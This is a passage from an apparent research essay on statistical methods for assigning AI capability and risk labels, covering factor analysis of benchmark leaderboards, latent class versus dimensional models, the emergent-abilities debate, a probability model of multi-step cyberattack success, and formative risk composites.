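Zhu also tested whether one number is enough to predict scores on a benchmark left out of the calculation. Zhu set aside one benchmark, summarised the other eleven as either a plain average or three factors, and predicted the missing scores for models not used to fit the prediction. For the economic benchmarks, the average accounted for 77% of the variance and the three factors for 81%. The gain was small, but its interval excluded zero, and the eight other benchmarks showed a similar gain. This result held for linear prediction methods, but methods based on decision trees, which were less accurate on the economic benchmarks, predicted better from the average.

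The structural test finds one dimension in the leaderboard, while the predictive test finds more than one. These results are compatible because the structural test has a high threshold for a second factor when the sample is small. With 96 configurations, parallel analysis keeps a second factor only if its eigenvalue exceeds 1.57, which is as much variance as about one and a half benchmarks. Keeping only one factor is therefore weak evidence that only one exists.

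The predictive test also raises a doubt about the 74.5% share. Used alone, the first of the three factors predicted only 11% of the variance in the economic benchmarks, compared with 77% for the plain average. The first factor in a three-factor solution can therefore be a poor measure of the general level.

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, compared six possible structures using results on individual questions rather than benchmark scores. The data covered six benchmarks and over 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard. Because the benchmarks contain thousands of questions, they fitted each structure to many random samples of questions and combined the results. The table shows the RMSEA, for which lower is better, and the AUC for held-out answers, which is the chance that the fitted structure gives a higher probability to a correct answer than to a wrong one.

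| Structure | RMSEA | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| A separate, unrelated factor for each benchmark | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| One general factor | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| Benchmark factors that depend on a general factor | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| Correlated benchmark factors | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| Bifactor: a general factor plus unrelated benchmark factors | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Bifactor with correlated benchmark factors | 0.04 | 0.77 |

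Hardy and colleagues prefer the plain bifactor model, in which every question depends on general ability and on one ability specific to its benchmark. The last structure fits the correlations slightly better but predicts new answers much worse, a typical sign of overfitting. A single general factor does reasonably well on both measures, so someone who needs only a rough ordering of models could justify using it.

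Local independence failed for some pairs of questions under all six structures. The flexible structures still fit well when Hardy and colleagues assigned questions to benchmarks at random, so a good fit doesn't show that the benchmark factors correspond to real abilities such as "reasoning" or "knowledge".

The choice between a total score and a general factor matters most for the highest-ranked models. Ranks by general factor correlated at 0.86 with the published ranks, and about 90% of models in the top tenth stayed there. But only one of the roughly forty models in the top 1% of the leaderboard was also in the top 1% on the general factor, so a label for the very best models would go to almost entirely different models depending on which score was used.

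### Related models and thin data

Factor analysis treats each model as an independent draw from a population, but many entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard are fine-tuned, merged or compressed versions of a few base models. Hardy and colleagues warn that treating these related models as independent makes results look more precise than they are and pulls the factors towards whatever the largest model families have in common.

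If n models come in families of m, with a correlation of r within each family, an average over all of them is about as precise as an average over n / (1 + (m − 1)r) independent models, by a standard formula for grouped samples. If the 4,395 models in Kearns's data came in families of 100 with a correlation of 0.8, they would be equivalent to about 55 independent models. This family size and correlation are invented, but a sample of several thousand models could easily contain far less information than its size suggests.

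Hardy and colleagues included these relationships in a separate analysis of what makes scores vary. The contributor, meaning who submitted the model and how they documented it, accounted for about 9% of the variation, architecture for 4%, and the type of tuning for 2%. Contributor is probably a proxy for unrecorded differences in training data and methods, which would explain why it accounts for more of the variation than architecture does.

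Frontier models pose the opposite problem, because there are so few of them. When Zhu kept only one row for each base model, the sample shrank from 96 rows to 89, and the first factor's share of the common variance rose from 74.5% to 90.2%. A statistic this sensitive to a small change in the sample is a poor basis for claims about how general AI capability is.

### One scale for models that took different tests

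Few models have been tested on all the same benchmarks, because old benchmarks become too easy and new ones appear. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines scores from many benchmarks into one capability number per model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the index, placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. Two models that share no benchmark can still be compared if other models' scores link the benchmarks they were tested on. The method assumes that one dimension is enough to describe a model's capability.

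Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, built a similar scale to measure how fast the price of AI has fallen at a fixed level of capability. It covers 782 models and 64 benchmarks. The formula is a two-parameter model for whole benchmark scores instead of single passes and fails:

logit(s_mk) = a_k(θ_m − d_k) + ε_mk

Here s_mk is model m's score on benchmark k as a proportion, and its logit is log(s_mk / (1 − s_mk)). θ_m is the model's capability, d_k and a_k are the benchmark's difficulty and discrimination, and ε_mk is the error term. Zhu fixes the scale by giving GPQA Diamond a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1. A model with θ = 1 should then score about 73% on it, and a model with θ = 2 about 88%.

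Only about 8% of possible model-benchmark pairs have a score. That is enough data to estimate one number per model but too little to check for further factors, and Zhu leaves open whether capability has one dimension or several. The scale has a rank correlation of 0.93 with Epoch's index across 504 models. Zhu gives this little weight because almost any competent measure of capability would correlate highly with the index.

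Ten "anchor" benchmarks, which have been run on both older and newer models, put those models on a common scale. This works only if the benchmarks have measurement invariance across release dates, meaning that equally capable models get similar scores regardless of when they were released. Zhu could test nine of the ten, and six lacked this invariance even after a correction for scores near the maximum. Contamination would produce this pattern, although models from different years also differ in other ways. Comparing models from before and after each benchmark's publication would test for contamination more directly, but seven of the anchors are older than nearly every model in the data.

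Zhu rebuilt the scale without the six suspect anchors. The new ranking was nearly identical to the old one, with a correlation of 0.998, but the distances between models changed enough to alter the main result. With the capability estimates taken at face value, the price of a given level of capability fell by about 59% a year using all ten anchors and by about 32% without the six. Under the method Zhu had chosen in advance, the difference was smaller and could have been due to chance.

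So a label for "at least as capable as GPT-4o" could still be correct if a few benchmarks are contaminated, because it depends only on the order of the models. A threshold such as "one unit above the best model of 2024" also depends on the distances between models, as does a forecast of when models will reach a threshold.

Saturation also damages a scale, because a benchmark whose scores crowd together near the maximum can't separate the best models. Under a counting rule, all of those models pass the benchmark. The strongest models were within 5 percentage points of the maximum on three of Zhu's benchmarks, within 2 points on one, and within 10 points on six.

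The estimates were most precise for the strongest models, although Zhu had expected saturation to make them least precise there. The median standard error was 0.084 for the top fifth of models and 0.187 for the bottom fifth, because evaluators run more benchmarks on frontier models. This is encouraging for labels with a high threshold, but the standard errors are valid only if the anchors are sound.

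### Questions that stronger models fail more often

The theorem that justifies counting passes assumes that stronger models are at least as likely to pass each indicator. Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, tested this assumption on the questions in six benchmarks. They ranked six models by overall performance on each benchmark and had each model answer every question 20 times. They then used a statistical test to flag questions that a stronger model answered correctly less often than a weaker one, by too much to be due to chance. They repeated this with two other sets of six models.

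The test flagged 48–58% of the questions in GPQA, 27–32% in MMLU (a broad knowledge benchmark), and 4–8% in MATH. It should flag at most about 5% of sound questions by accident, so the share for MATH is close to what chance would produce, while the share for GPQA is far higher. A flag doesn't prove that a question is faulty, because a weak model may happen to favour the right option on a multiple-choice question that none of the models can solve.

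Hu and colleagues flagged 4% and 9% of the questions in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, when all six models came from the same family, but 28% when the models came from different developers. If each developer's training makes different questions easy, the relationship between a question and ability depends on the developer, which violates measurement invariance. An evaluator who checks a benchmark on a single family of models could miss the problem.

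These results are about single questions, but the indicators for a label are usually whole benchmarks. By Stout's result, a long benchmark can tolerate some questions of this kind, but we can't assume the same of a hazard evaluation made up of a few long tasks.

### Rating what each task demands

Factors and item parameters depend on which models are in the data, so they can change when new models are added. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) avoids this dependence by rating the tasks instead. Burden and colleagues used the difficulty scales from its method, ADeLe, to decide which models are general-purpose.

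ADeLe has 18 rubrics, covering abilities such as logical reasoning, areas of knowledge such as the natural sciences, and features such as how unusual a task is. Each rubric describes levels of demand from 0 to 5 and above, with examples. GPT-4o used all 18 to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. Its ratings agreed closely with the consensus of five people (0.86 on average, where 1 is perfect agreement).

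To measure one ability, Zhou and colleagues select the questions on which no other demand is higher than the demand for that ability. They plot the model's success rate against the level of demand and find the level at which it succeeds half the time. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for example, has an ability of 4.3 for natural sciences, based on about 3,800 questions on which it averaged 62%. Repeating the hardest of those questions 500 times would lower the average to below 40% but leave the ability at 4.3. The calculation doesn't use other models' results, so it can be applied to a single model.

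A profile of abilities also helps predict failures. Suppose a model has levels of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four abilities, and a task demands levels of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail because it is two levels short on the second ability and, as under an "all" rule, its surplus on the third doesn't make up for that. Zhou and colleagues found that the demand ratings predicted success on kinds of task new to the prediction method better than rival methods based on the text of the question.

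ADeLe profiles depend on the people who write the rubrics instead of on a population of models. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, used the same approach with a different list of 18 capabilities, so the same model can have two quite different profiles. They also consider whether it is circular for one language model to rate tasks that test other language models, and reply that the rating model only applies criteria that people wrote and that such ratings agree with those of human experts. This is a good answer for tasks that experts can rate themselves, but it is less reassuring for tasks at the limit of what people can do.

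ADeLe also doesn't determine whether its 18 abilities vary independently across models. Zhou and colleagues found that knowledge depended mostly on model size, while training models to reason step by step improved their logical reasoning and their understanding of other minds. Since different changes improve different abilities, a single general factor can't fully explain how the abilities vary.

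### What a general factor supports

Most benchmarks rank models in broadly the same order, which is reasonable evidence for having a general capability label and for basing it on a single score, as Hobbhahn and colleagues propose.

A label for a specific hazard is much harder to justify in this way. Kearns, Hardy and colleagues, and Zhu, in the leaderboard study, used benchmarks that cover knowledge, reasoning, coding, following instructions and professional work. None of these benchmarks tests biological or cyber misuse, so the general factor describes what these other tasks have in common.

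Even where the general level predicts a benchmark well, individual models' scores remain considerably uncertain. In Zhu's test, the average of the other benchmarks predicted economic scores with a typical error of 0.47 standard deviations. If errors of that size are normally distributed, a model predicted to score one standard deviation above the mean has about a 28% chance of being in the top tenth. A developer who assigned labels from such predictions would often be wrong.

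Some abilities are barely related to the general level. In his price study, Zhu estimated a separate ability from the answers to individual questions on each of five benchmarks. The median rank correlation between these abilities and θ was 0.73, but for chess puzzles it was only 0.10. Tuning can also raise one skill without raising the general level. Hardy and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models were much better on the factor specific to IFEval, a test of following instructions, but slightly worse on the general factor. Model size had almost no effect on the IFEval factor. If cyber skill responds to specialised training in the same way, a model could become dangerous with little change in its general score.

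Researchers could test this directly by adapting Zhu's proposed method for new benchmarks. They would remove the influence of release date from every score and check whether the hazard evaluations form their own factor. They would then try to predict the hazard scores from general benchmarks, leaving out all the evaluations for that hazard at once. Zhu left out only one economic benchmark at a time, so the other three could help predict it. If the hazard scores contain reliable differences that the general benchmarks can't predict, the hazard needs its own indicators.

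Until a developer has such results for its own evaluations, it could use the general score, with a wide safety margin, to decide which models need hazard tests. If hazard scores were as predictable as Zhu's economic benchmarks, a model with a predicted score about 0.8 standard deviations below the hazard threshold would have a 5% chance of exceeding it, so a developer willing to accept that chance would set its cutoff there. This margin wouldn't be safe for a model with specialised training in security, because the estimate of prediction error comes from a leaderboard of mostly general-purpose models.

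## Whether the labels mark real boundaries

The boundary between High and "not High" could be any of three things. It could be a gap in capability itself, with most AI models well below or well above some level and few in between. It could be a point on a smooth range of capability past which harm climbs quickly. Temperature has no gap at 0 °C, for example, but water pipes start to burst below it. Or it could be a line that people drew because they needed one to make a decision, like the voting age.

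A label can be useful even when scores show no gap between groups and outcomes show no sudden change at any score. Toffalini, Calderan and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Categories or dimensions?* that attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) is a continuous dimension, and they cite evidence that impairment rises steadily with symptoms rather than setting in at a particular point. They still accept that severity, impairment and the expected benefit of support can justify a cut-off for treatment.

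The AI labels in use imply different kinds of boundary. OpenAI's Critical label covers capabilities that open a new kind of route to severe harm, which implies a bend, where the risk changes in kind. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations looks more like a line drawn across a continuous scale, since nobody has shown that a model changes in kind at that amount of training. Neither label requires a gap between separate groups of models, though a phrase like "a High model" makes it easy to assume one.

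### Classes instead of a scale

The latent-variable models that justify counting passes treat θ as a continuous scale. A latent class model replaces the scale with a small number of classes. Class c contains a share π_c of all AI models, and its members pass indicator j with probability p_jc. Within a class, the indicators are independent. The probability of a pattern of results x, with x_j = 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, is then

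P(x) = Σ_c π_c P(x | c), where P(x | c) = Π_j p_jc^(x_j) (1 − p_jc)^(1 − x_j)

Bayes' rule turns this into a posterior probability, which is the probability that an AI model with results x belongs to class c:

P(c | x) = π_c P(x | c) / P(x)

The evaluator usually assigns each AI model to the class with the highest posterior.

The earlier error calculation for six tests used a latent class model with two classes: dangerous models, which passed each test with probability 0.9, and harmless ones, which passed with probability 0.05. Each pass multiplies the odds of danger by 0.9 / 0.05, or 18, and each fail divides them by 0.95 / 0.1, or 9.5. If 10% of AI models are dangerous, the starting odds are 1 to 9, and the posterior probability is 0.4% after two passes out of six, 43% after three and 99.2% after four. If only 1% are dangerous, the probability is 6% after three passes and 92% after four.

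The formula behind the 99.2% assumes that every AI model belongs to one class or the other, so the figure isn't evidence that High models are a distinct group. De Boeck, Wilson and Acton (2005) set a more demanding standard in *A conceptual and psychometric framework for distinguishing categories and dimensions*. For groups to be like categories, the members of each group must be alike, and the groups must differ qualitatively. If members vary within each group and the groups differ only in amount, the structure is like a dimension.

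### Why a good fit doesn't prove there are classes

Suppose an evaluator fits two classes to a table of benchmark scores and they reproduce every correlation. A single continuous factor would have done equally well. Let a share π of AI models belong to the upper class, let d_j be the difference between the class averages on benchmark j, and let the benchmarks be unrelated within each class. The covariance of any two benchmarks is then

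Cov(X_j, X_k) = π(1 − π) d_j d_k

Under a one-factor model, the covariance between indicators j and k is λ_jλ_k, where λ_j is the loading of indicator j. Under a two-class model, it is π(1 − π)d_jd_k, where π is the proportion of systems in one class and d_j is the difference between the class means on indicator j. The two covariances are identical if each λ_j equals d_j√(π(1 − π)). More generally, m + 1 classes can reproduce the covariances from m continuous factors. The statistician David Bartholomew set out this equivalence in 1987, and Peter Molenaar and Alexander von Eye discussed it in *On the arbitrary nature of latent variables* (1994).

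The benchmarks in Zhu's leaderboard study had an average correlation of 0.79. Two equal-sized classes of AI models would produce the same correlation if their averages were 1.78 standard deviations apart on every benchmark and scores were uncorrelated within each class. The correlation alone therefore can't show whether capability varies along a scale or models fall into two classes.

The rest of the data may show whether the labels mark real boundaries. In this example, the classes would be almost four within-class standard deviations apart, so a histogram of scores on any benchmark would show two separate humps. But with a correlation of 0.36, the classes would be only 1.5 within-class standard deviations apart, and two normal distributions of equal size and spread merge into one hump when they are less than two standard deviations apart. A statistical fit to the full distribution of scores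 can detect subtler differences. Halpin, Dolan and colleagues (2011), in *On the relation between the linear factor model and the latent profile model*, found that a two-class model fitted this way underestimates the covariances when the data come from one normally distributed factor.

Researchers who fit only class models won't notice when continuous factors cause the correlations between indicators, and they may add more classes instead. Lubke and Neale (2006) warn of this in *Distinguishing between latent classes and continuous factors*. They also warn that researchers who fit only factor models to a mixed population can end up with too many factors.

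*Latent Profiles of Self-Reported Patient Privacy Protection Practices Among Hospital Healthcare Workers* (2026) shows that a simple comparison can test whether labels mark real boundaries. The study sorts staff into three profiles, but it also reports how well continuous models fit by BIC, which penalises extra parameters and is better when lower. The three-profile model scored 5733.1, the one-factor model 5723.5 and the two-factor model 5676.1. Both continuous models therefore fit better than the three profiles, although the two factors may partly reflect how the questions were worded.

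A factor mixture model allows both classes and differences of degree within them. For an AI model in class c, the score on indicator j is

X_j = μ_jc + λ_jcθ + ε_j

A factor mixture model with one class is the ordinary factor model. If every loading is zero, it is a class model for continuous scores. Evaluators can fit several versions and compare how well they fit. In Lubke and Neale's simulations, this comparison usually identified the true structure, but success depended on how far apart the classes were and how many cases each contained. There may be only a handful of AI models that anyone would call Critical, so the method is unlikely to work for that label.

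The answer may also combine kinds and continua. Borsboom, Rhemtulla and colleagues (2016) argue in *Kinds versus continua* that the two are not mutually exclusive and that there are other possibilities. They discuss models in which the same disorder is continuous for some people and categorical for others.

### Searching for classes in people

The psychologist Paul Meehl and his colleagues developed the taxometric method to test directly whether classes exist. Meehl suspected that vulnerability to schizophrenia was a "taxon", a class that exists whether or not anyone draws a boundary around it.

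MAXCOV, one of the method's procedures, uses the covariance formula above. The researcher sorts people by one indicator, cuts the list into slices and calculates the covariance of two other indicators within each slice. If there are two classes, that covariance is p(1 − p)d_jd_k, where p is the upper class's share of the slice. It is highest where the slice is split evenly between the classes, and close to zero at the ends, where nearly everyone belongs to one class. With class averages 1.78 standard deviations apart, it would be 0.79 in an evenly split slice and 0.15 in a slice with 5% from the upper class. If there is only a continuous dimension, the covariance should be roughly the same in every slice.

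Researchers used to judge such curves by eye. Since 2007, most have used the Comparison Curve Fit Index (CCFI). They simulate one dataset with classes and another with a dimension, both matched to the real sample, and use the index to compare how closely each one's curve resembles the curve from the real data. A CCFI above 0.55 is evidence for classes, one below 0.45 is evidence for a dimension, and anything between is ambiguous.

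*Dimensions over categories* (Haslam, McGrath and colleagues, 2020) combined 317 findings from 183 articles that used the index. The average was 0.40 (95% confidence interval 0.37 to 0.42), and 75.7% of findings favoured a dimension, 16.7% favoured classes and 7.6% were ambiguous. None of the 17 subject areas showed clear overall support for classes, and mental disorders (0.42) weren't significantly more class-like than ordinary differences such as personality (0.36). Six psychological variables remained plausible classes, though most had only one independent replication: alcohol use disorder, intermittent explosive disorder, problem gambling, autism, suicide risk and paedophilia.

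The findings depended heavily on whether a study used the index. Among 185 findings without it, 57.8% favoured classes. In Meehl's original case, schizotypy (a set of traits related to schizophrenia), 29 of 33 findings without the index favoured classes, compared with only one of 11 with it. Haslam and colleagues state that studies with the index were 4.88 times more likely to favour a dimension after adjusting for subject area. This seems to refer to odds, since the unadjusted shares of clear findings that favoured a dimension differed only about twofold, at 82% with the index and 42% without.

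One objection is that the method might miss rare classes. Haslam and colleagues reply that results were nearly the same in clinical samples, where disorders are common, as in community samples. That is a good answer for psychiatry, but it wouldn't reassure someone looking for a class of dangerous AI models with only three members.

### Models released in generations

AI models can look like two classes because nobody released anything in between. Suppose a developer releases three sizes of model one year, which score 40, 43 and 46 on a test, and three more the next year, which score 66, 69 and 72. A latent class analysis would probably find two well-separated classes. But the newer models would have scored 50 and 60 at some stage of their training, and the developer didn't release those versions.

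Toffalini and colleagues simulated almost the same mistake. They generated one continuous trait, measured it with three indicators and gave a diagnosis to everyone in the top 1%. They then merged a sample of 1,000 people from the general population with 1,000 separately recruited people who had the diagnosis, as researchers often do when a condition is rare. Over 1,000 simulations, the median CCFI was 0.88 and the lowest was at least 0.80, which is strong support for classes that didn't exist. When they drew all 2,000 people from the general population, the median was 0.47. Gaussian mixture clustering, a different method, also produced false evidence of classes when the samples were merged.

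Their review of 14 published studies found a similar pattern. Of the 31 analyses in which researchers had merged groups, or probably had, 20 favoured classes, compared with only eight of the other 54. All the studies that found autism as a whole to be a distinct class involved some merging, which weakens the case for one of the six candidates from 2020. Haslam and colleagues found little sign that merged samples had an effect across their whole dataset, so the problem may be worse in autism research than elsewhere.

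An evaluator who compares a few frontier models with a few small open ones is merging groups too. Public leaderboards add to the problem because they include families of related models, which a statistical procedure could wrongly separate into classes. The best check is to test models that fall between the groups. Developers save copies of a model at intervals during training, and running the same evaluations on these copies would show whether capability jumps or whether the intermediate levels just hadn't been measured.

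AI models may still be more likely than people to fall into real classes, because some differences between models come from deliberate choices, such as whether to train a model to reason step by step. But even that difference has degrees. Zhu's leaderboard lists the same model at several settings for how long it reasons.

A gap in scores that results from the release schedule can still be convenient. Any threshold from 47 to 66 gives the six invented models the same labels, so there are no borderline cases to argue about until someone releases a model that scores in that range, such as 55.

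### The dispute over emergent abilities

In 2022, many researchers thought they had found abrupt boundaries in AI capability. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, by Wei and colleagues, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On some tasks, accuracy was no better than chance until models reached a certain scale, and then it rose well above chance. Wei and colleagues' paper has been cited more than 5,500 times, according to *Emergence* (2025), a survey of the idea across several sciences.

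Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that the jumps could come from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose a correct answer has ten tokens and a model gets each one right with the same probability, independently of the others. When that probability rises from 80% to 95%, the exact-match score, which credits only fully correct answers, jumps from 11% to 60%. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that accuracy and exact-match scores jump with scale, while the probability of each token and the model's loss, which measures its prediction errors, change smoothly.

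Later work supports neither side completely. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) reports that Du and colleagues related abilities to a model's loss in pre-training (its initial training on large amounts of text) instead of its size. On some tasks, performance began to improve only once the loss fell below a certain level, even with smoother scoring. The review concludes that whether a jump is real depends on the task and on how the model learns. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) describes another explanation, in which larger models get predictably better at using examples in a prompt and following instructions, and this makes other abilities seem to appear suddenly. It also notes that some researchers call an ability "emergent" merely because nobody trained the model to have it, whether or not it appears suddenly.

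For labels, the dispute is about a bend in the relation between loss and performance, rather than a gap between AI models. Du and colleagues' turning point is compatible with loss that varies smoothly from one model to the next. Whether Schaeffer and colleagues' argument counts against a label depends on the harm. Scoring only perfect answers is misleading if a nearly correct answer is nearly as useful, but it is the right measure if nothing happens until every part is correct.

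### An attack with eight steps

If an attack on a computer network has eight steps that must all succeed, and an AI model completes each step independently with probability p, the attack succeeds with probability p⁸. If the model gets up to three independent tries at each step, each step succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)³, and the attack succeeds with probability [1 − (1 − p)³]⁸.

| Success at each step, per try | Whole attack, one try per step | Whole attack, up to three tries per step |
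|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.1% | 14% |
| 50% | 0.4% | 34% |
| 60% | 1.7% | 59% |
| 70% | 5.8% | 80% |
| 80% | 17% | 94% |
| 90% | 43% | 99% |
| 95% | 66% | over 99% |
| 99% | 92% | over 99% |

With one try per step, raising the success rate of every step by one percentage point adds about 0.06 points to the success rate of the whole attack when the steps start at 50%, and about 3.8 points when they start at 90%. The danger is therefore concentrated near the top of the scale. A label that starts there marks a real difference in danger, even though every skill improves smoothly and the AI models could be spread evenly along the scale.

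The position of the bend depends on the network's defences as well as the AI model. The attack succeeds half the time at a p of 92% if the model gets one try per step, but at a p of 56% if it gets three. A defender who locks out intruders after one mistake therefore moves the bend much higher, and a label fixed at one capability level would be right for only some networks.

How sudden the rise looks also depends on the scale used for skill. It looks abrupt on the scale of success per step, where the whole attack goes from 10% to 90% success while each step goes from 75% to 98.7%. But the last few percentage points may be the hardest to gain. If progress adds a constant amount to the log-odds of success at each step, as in an item response model, the attack takes 3.2 units of progress to rise from 10% to 90%, compared with 4.4 for a single step. The attack's rise is then only about a quarter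 shorter, and the more important difference is that it starts 3.3 units later. A developer who tests the steps separately would detect the danger well before one who tests only the complete attack.

If steps tend to succeed or fail together, perhaps because they all depend on the same tool, the complete attack succeeds more often at low skill and the curve bends less sharply. Real attacks also have alternative routes, so a model that fails at one step may find a way around it.

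The UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network seems to show a steep rise, since GPT-5.6 Sol never broke in and the two Astra models did so in every completed run. But even in the eight-step example with one try per step, overall success rises from 1% to 99% only if success on each step rises from 56% to 99.9%, so a small gain in skill wouldn't produce a change that large. The result may reflect the gap in skill between the two generations as much as a bend in the curve. Running the same test on saved copies from Astra's training would help separate these explanations.

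## Labels for risk, which is composed of parts

Suppose an evaluator gives several AI models four maths benchmarks, in algebra, geometry, probability and calculus. A model that is better at maths will probably do better on all four, so the scores should rise and fall together. The benchmarks are reflective indicators, meaning that the attribute the evaluator wants to measure causes the scores. All the latent-variable models that justify counting passes assume reflective indicators.

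Suppose a regulator wants to label the same models by risk. It rates each one on capability, propensity (the tendency to act harmfully when able to), reach (how many people use it) and the weakness of its safeguards. These four factors produce the risk and are not effects of a hidden "riskiness" inside the model, so they need not rise and fall together. A score that combines them is a formative composite, a quantity made up of indicators that need not share a cause.

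Bollen and Diamantopoulos (2017), in *In Defense of Causal-Formative Indicators*, suggest telling the two apart by imagining a change in the indicator and asking whether the thing of interest would change too. *Comparing alternative methods of measuring cumulative risk based on multiple risk indicators* applies this test to risk factors in children's lives, such as a parent's substance use. If a developer trains a model on the answers to the geometry benchmark, its geometry score rises but its mathematical ability doesn't. If the developer removes a filter that blocks questions about weapons, the safeguards rating gets worse and the risk goes up.

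### Correlations, omissions and weights

Test designers usually want their indicators to correlate. A common measure of this is Cronbach's alpha, which for n standardised indicators with an average correlation of r is nr / (1 + (n − 1)r). If the four maths benchmarks have an average correlation of 0.6, alpha is 0.86, which most researchers would consider good.

For the risk ratings, suppose that capability, propensity and reach correlate at 0.3 with one another, and that weakness of safeguards correlates at −0.3 with each of them because developers protect their most powerful and popular models best. The average correlation is then zero, and so is alpha. The usual remedy is to drop the indicator that doesn't fit, here weakness of safeguards. That would raise alpha to 0.56, but the risk measure would no longer account for safeguards.

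Dropping the calculus benchmark lowers alpha from 0.86 to 0.82, but the other three still measure maths, a little less precisely. Dropping reach changes what the risk label means, because the regulator would then give the same rating to a model with a hundred users and an otherwise identical one with a hundred million. In *Reflective, formative, hybrid, and composite measurement models in social science research*, Kruasom (2026) makes the general point that changing a composite's indicators or weights changes what it means.

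In a factor model, the correlations between indicators determine the loadings. In a composite, someone has to choose the weights:

C = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_nx_n

Here x₁ to x_n are the ratings, and the weights w₁ to w_n represent how much each one matters. The regulator cannot learn from correlations whether safeguards matter twice as much as reach. Principal component analysis, which Hobbhahn and colleagues used on capability benchmarks, would produce weights for the risk ratings, but with the invented correlations those weights would be absurd. All four would have the same size, but the one for weakness of safeguards would have the opposite sign, so a model's risk score would fall when its safeguards got worse.

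Carefully chosen weights can still mislead. If capability and safeguards have equal weights, but the standard deviation across models is 20 for capability ratings and 5 for safeguards ratings, capability contributes 16 times as much variance to the score. The ranking will then mostly follow capability.

### The dispute over formative measurement

Bollen and Lennox argued in 1991 that the usual rules for choosing indicators don't apply when the indicators determine the construct. The standard example is socioeconomic status. People have high status because they are wealthy or well educated.

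*The Fallacy of Formative Measurement* (Edwards, 2011) rejects this approach. Edwards compares a formative construct to a survey question that asks for a single rating of an employee's task performance, dedication and helpfulness. Nobody can tell what a middling answer means, and adding up three separate answers creates the same ambiguity. Formative models also treat each indicator as free of error, although even a factual figure such as parental income contains mistakes.

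Edwards's objection about estimation is harder to answer. The indicators alone can't determine the weights in a formative model, so researchers have to add outcomes and find the weights that best predict them. The construct then depends on which outcomes they chose. If a regulator fitted its risk score to losses from online fraud, reach would probably get a large weight, whereas capability probably would if the score were fitted to deaths from engineered diseases. Both scores would be called "risk", but they could rank the same models differently.

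He also objects to the causal language. If a construct consists of its indicators, they are parts of it, and a part doesn't cause the whole.

Bollen and Diamantopoulos reply to seven criticisms of this sort. They maintain that constructs exist independently of their indicators, that theory has to determine the direction of causation, and that a construct's meaning can shift in reflective models too. Rhemtulla, van Bork and Borsboom (2015) take an intermediate position in *Calling Models With Causal Indicators "Measurement Models" Implies More Than They Can Deliver*. They agree that psychologists assume reflective indicators too readily, but they don't think a model with causal indicators should be called a measurement model.

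Some of the disagreement comes from using one word for two models. Kruasom separates the composite C, which a formula defines exactly, from a causal-indicator model:

η = γ₁x₁ + γ₂x₂ + … + γ_nx_n + ζ

In this model, η is something real that the indicators influence, each γ is the size of one indicator's influence, and ζ covers causes not included among the indicators. The expected harm from releasing an AI model fits this description because it exists whether or not anyone scores it. Here ζ would include how many people want to do harm and how well their targets can defend themselves. But estimating each γ would require data on severe harms, which developers are trying to prevent. In practice, they have to choose the weights by judgement, so the result is a composite.

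Edwards seems right that such a score isn't a measurement, at least not in the sense that a maths score can be. That matters less if people treat the score as a rule for making decisions. He recommends keeping reflective measures and arranging them differently, which also suits AI labels. An evaluator could use several benchmarks to measure capability and several independent red teams to measure safeguards, check that the indicators within each component agree, and only then combine the components by a stated rule. This also lets the evaluator estimate the error in each component.

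### Fitting a common cause that isn't there

*Worse Than Measurement Error* (Rhemtulla, van Bork and Borsboom, 2020) shows that fitting a common-factor model to data that no common factor produced can severely bias estimates of how the construct relates to other variables, even when the model fits perfectly.

Suppose a regulator has four risk ratings, measured without error, and every pair has a correlation of 0.1. Each rating is equally correlated with later losses, and the sum of the ratings has a correlation of 0.5 with those losses. A one-factor model reproduces these correlations exactly, so fit statistics would not reveal a problem. But the model attributes to θ only what the ratings share and treats the rest as error. It corrects for that error by dividing the sum's correlation with losses by the square root of alpha. Alpha here is 0.31, so the estimated correlation between θ and losses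 is 0.90. The regulator would conclude that "risk" explains about 81% of the variance in losses, when the sum it can calculate explains only 25%.

Using a plain sum can also be a mistake, because if the ratings contain error, the sum includes it and will usually understate the relationship. *Worse Than Measurement Error* concludes that researchers need substantive as well as statistical reasons for their choice of model. For a risk label, that means explaining how each component contributes to harm.

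### Ten abilities at ten per cent each

Good fit can't justify a composite, so its designers should state its purpose, defend its weights and carry out a sensitivity analysis. The purpose matters because a score for deciding which models to test further may need different components from one for deciding which to release. A sensitivity analysis involves recalculating the score under other reasonable choices and reporting which conclusions still hold. The OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ask for one in their handbook on composite indicators.

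In AI, for example, *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposes a score for artificial general intelligence. To count as AGI, an AI must at least match a well-educated adult in both the range and the level of its mental abilities. Each of ten abilities is worth up to 10 points. The paper scores two OpenAI models that newer ones have since overtaken.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
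|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

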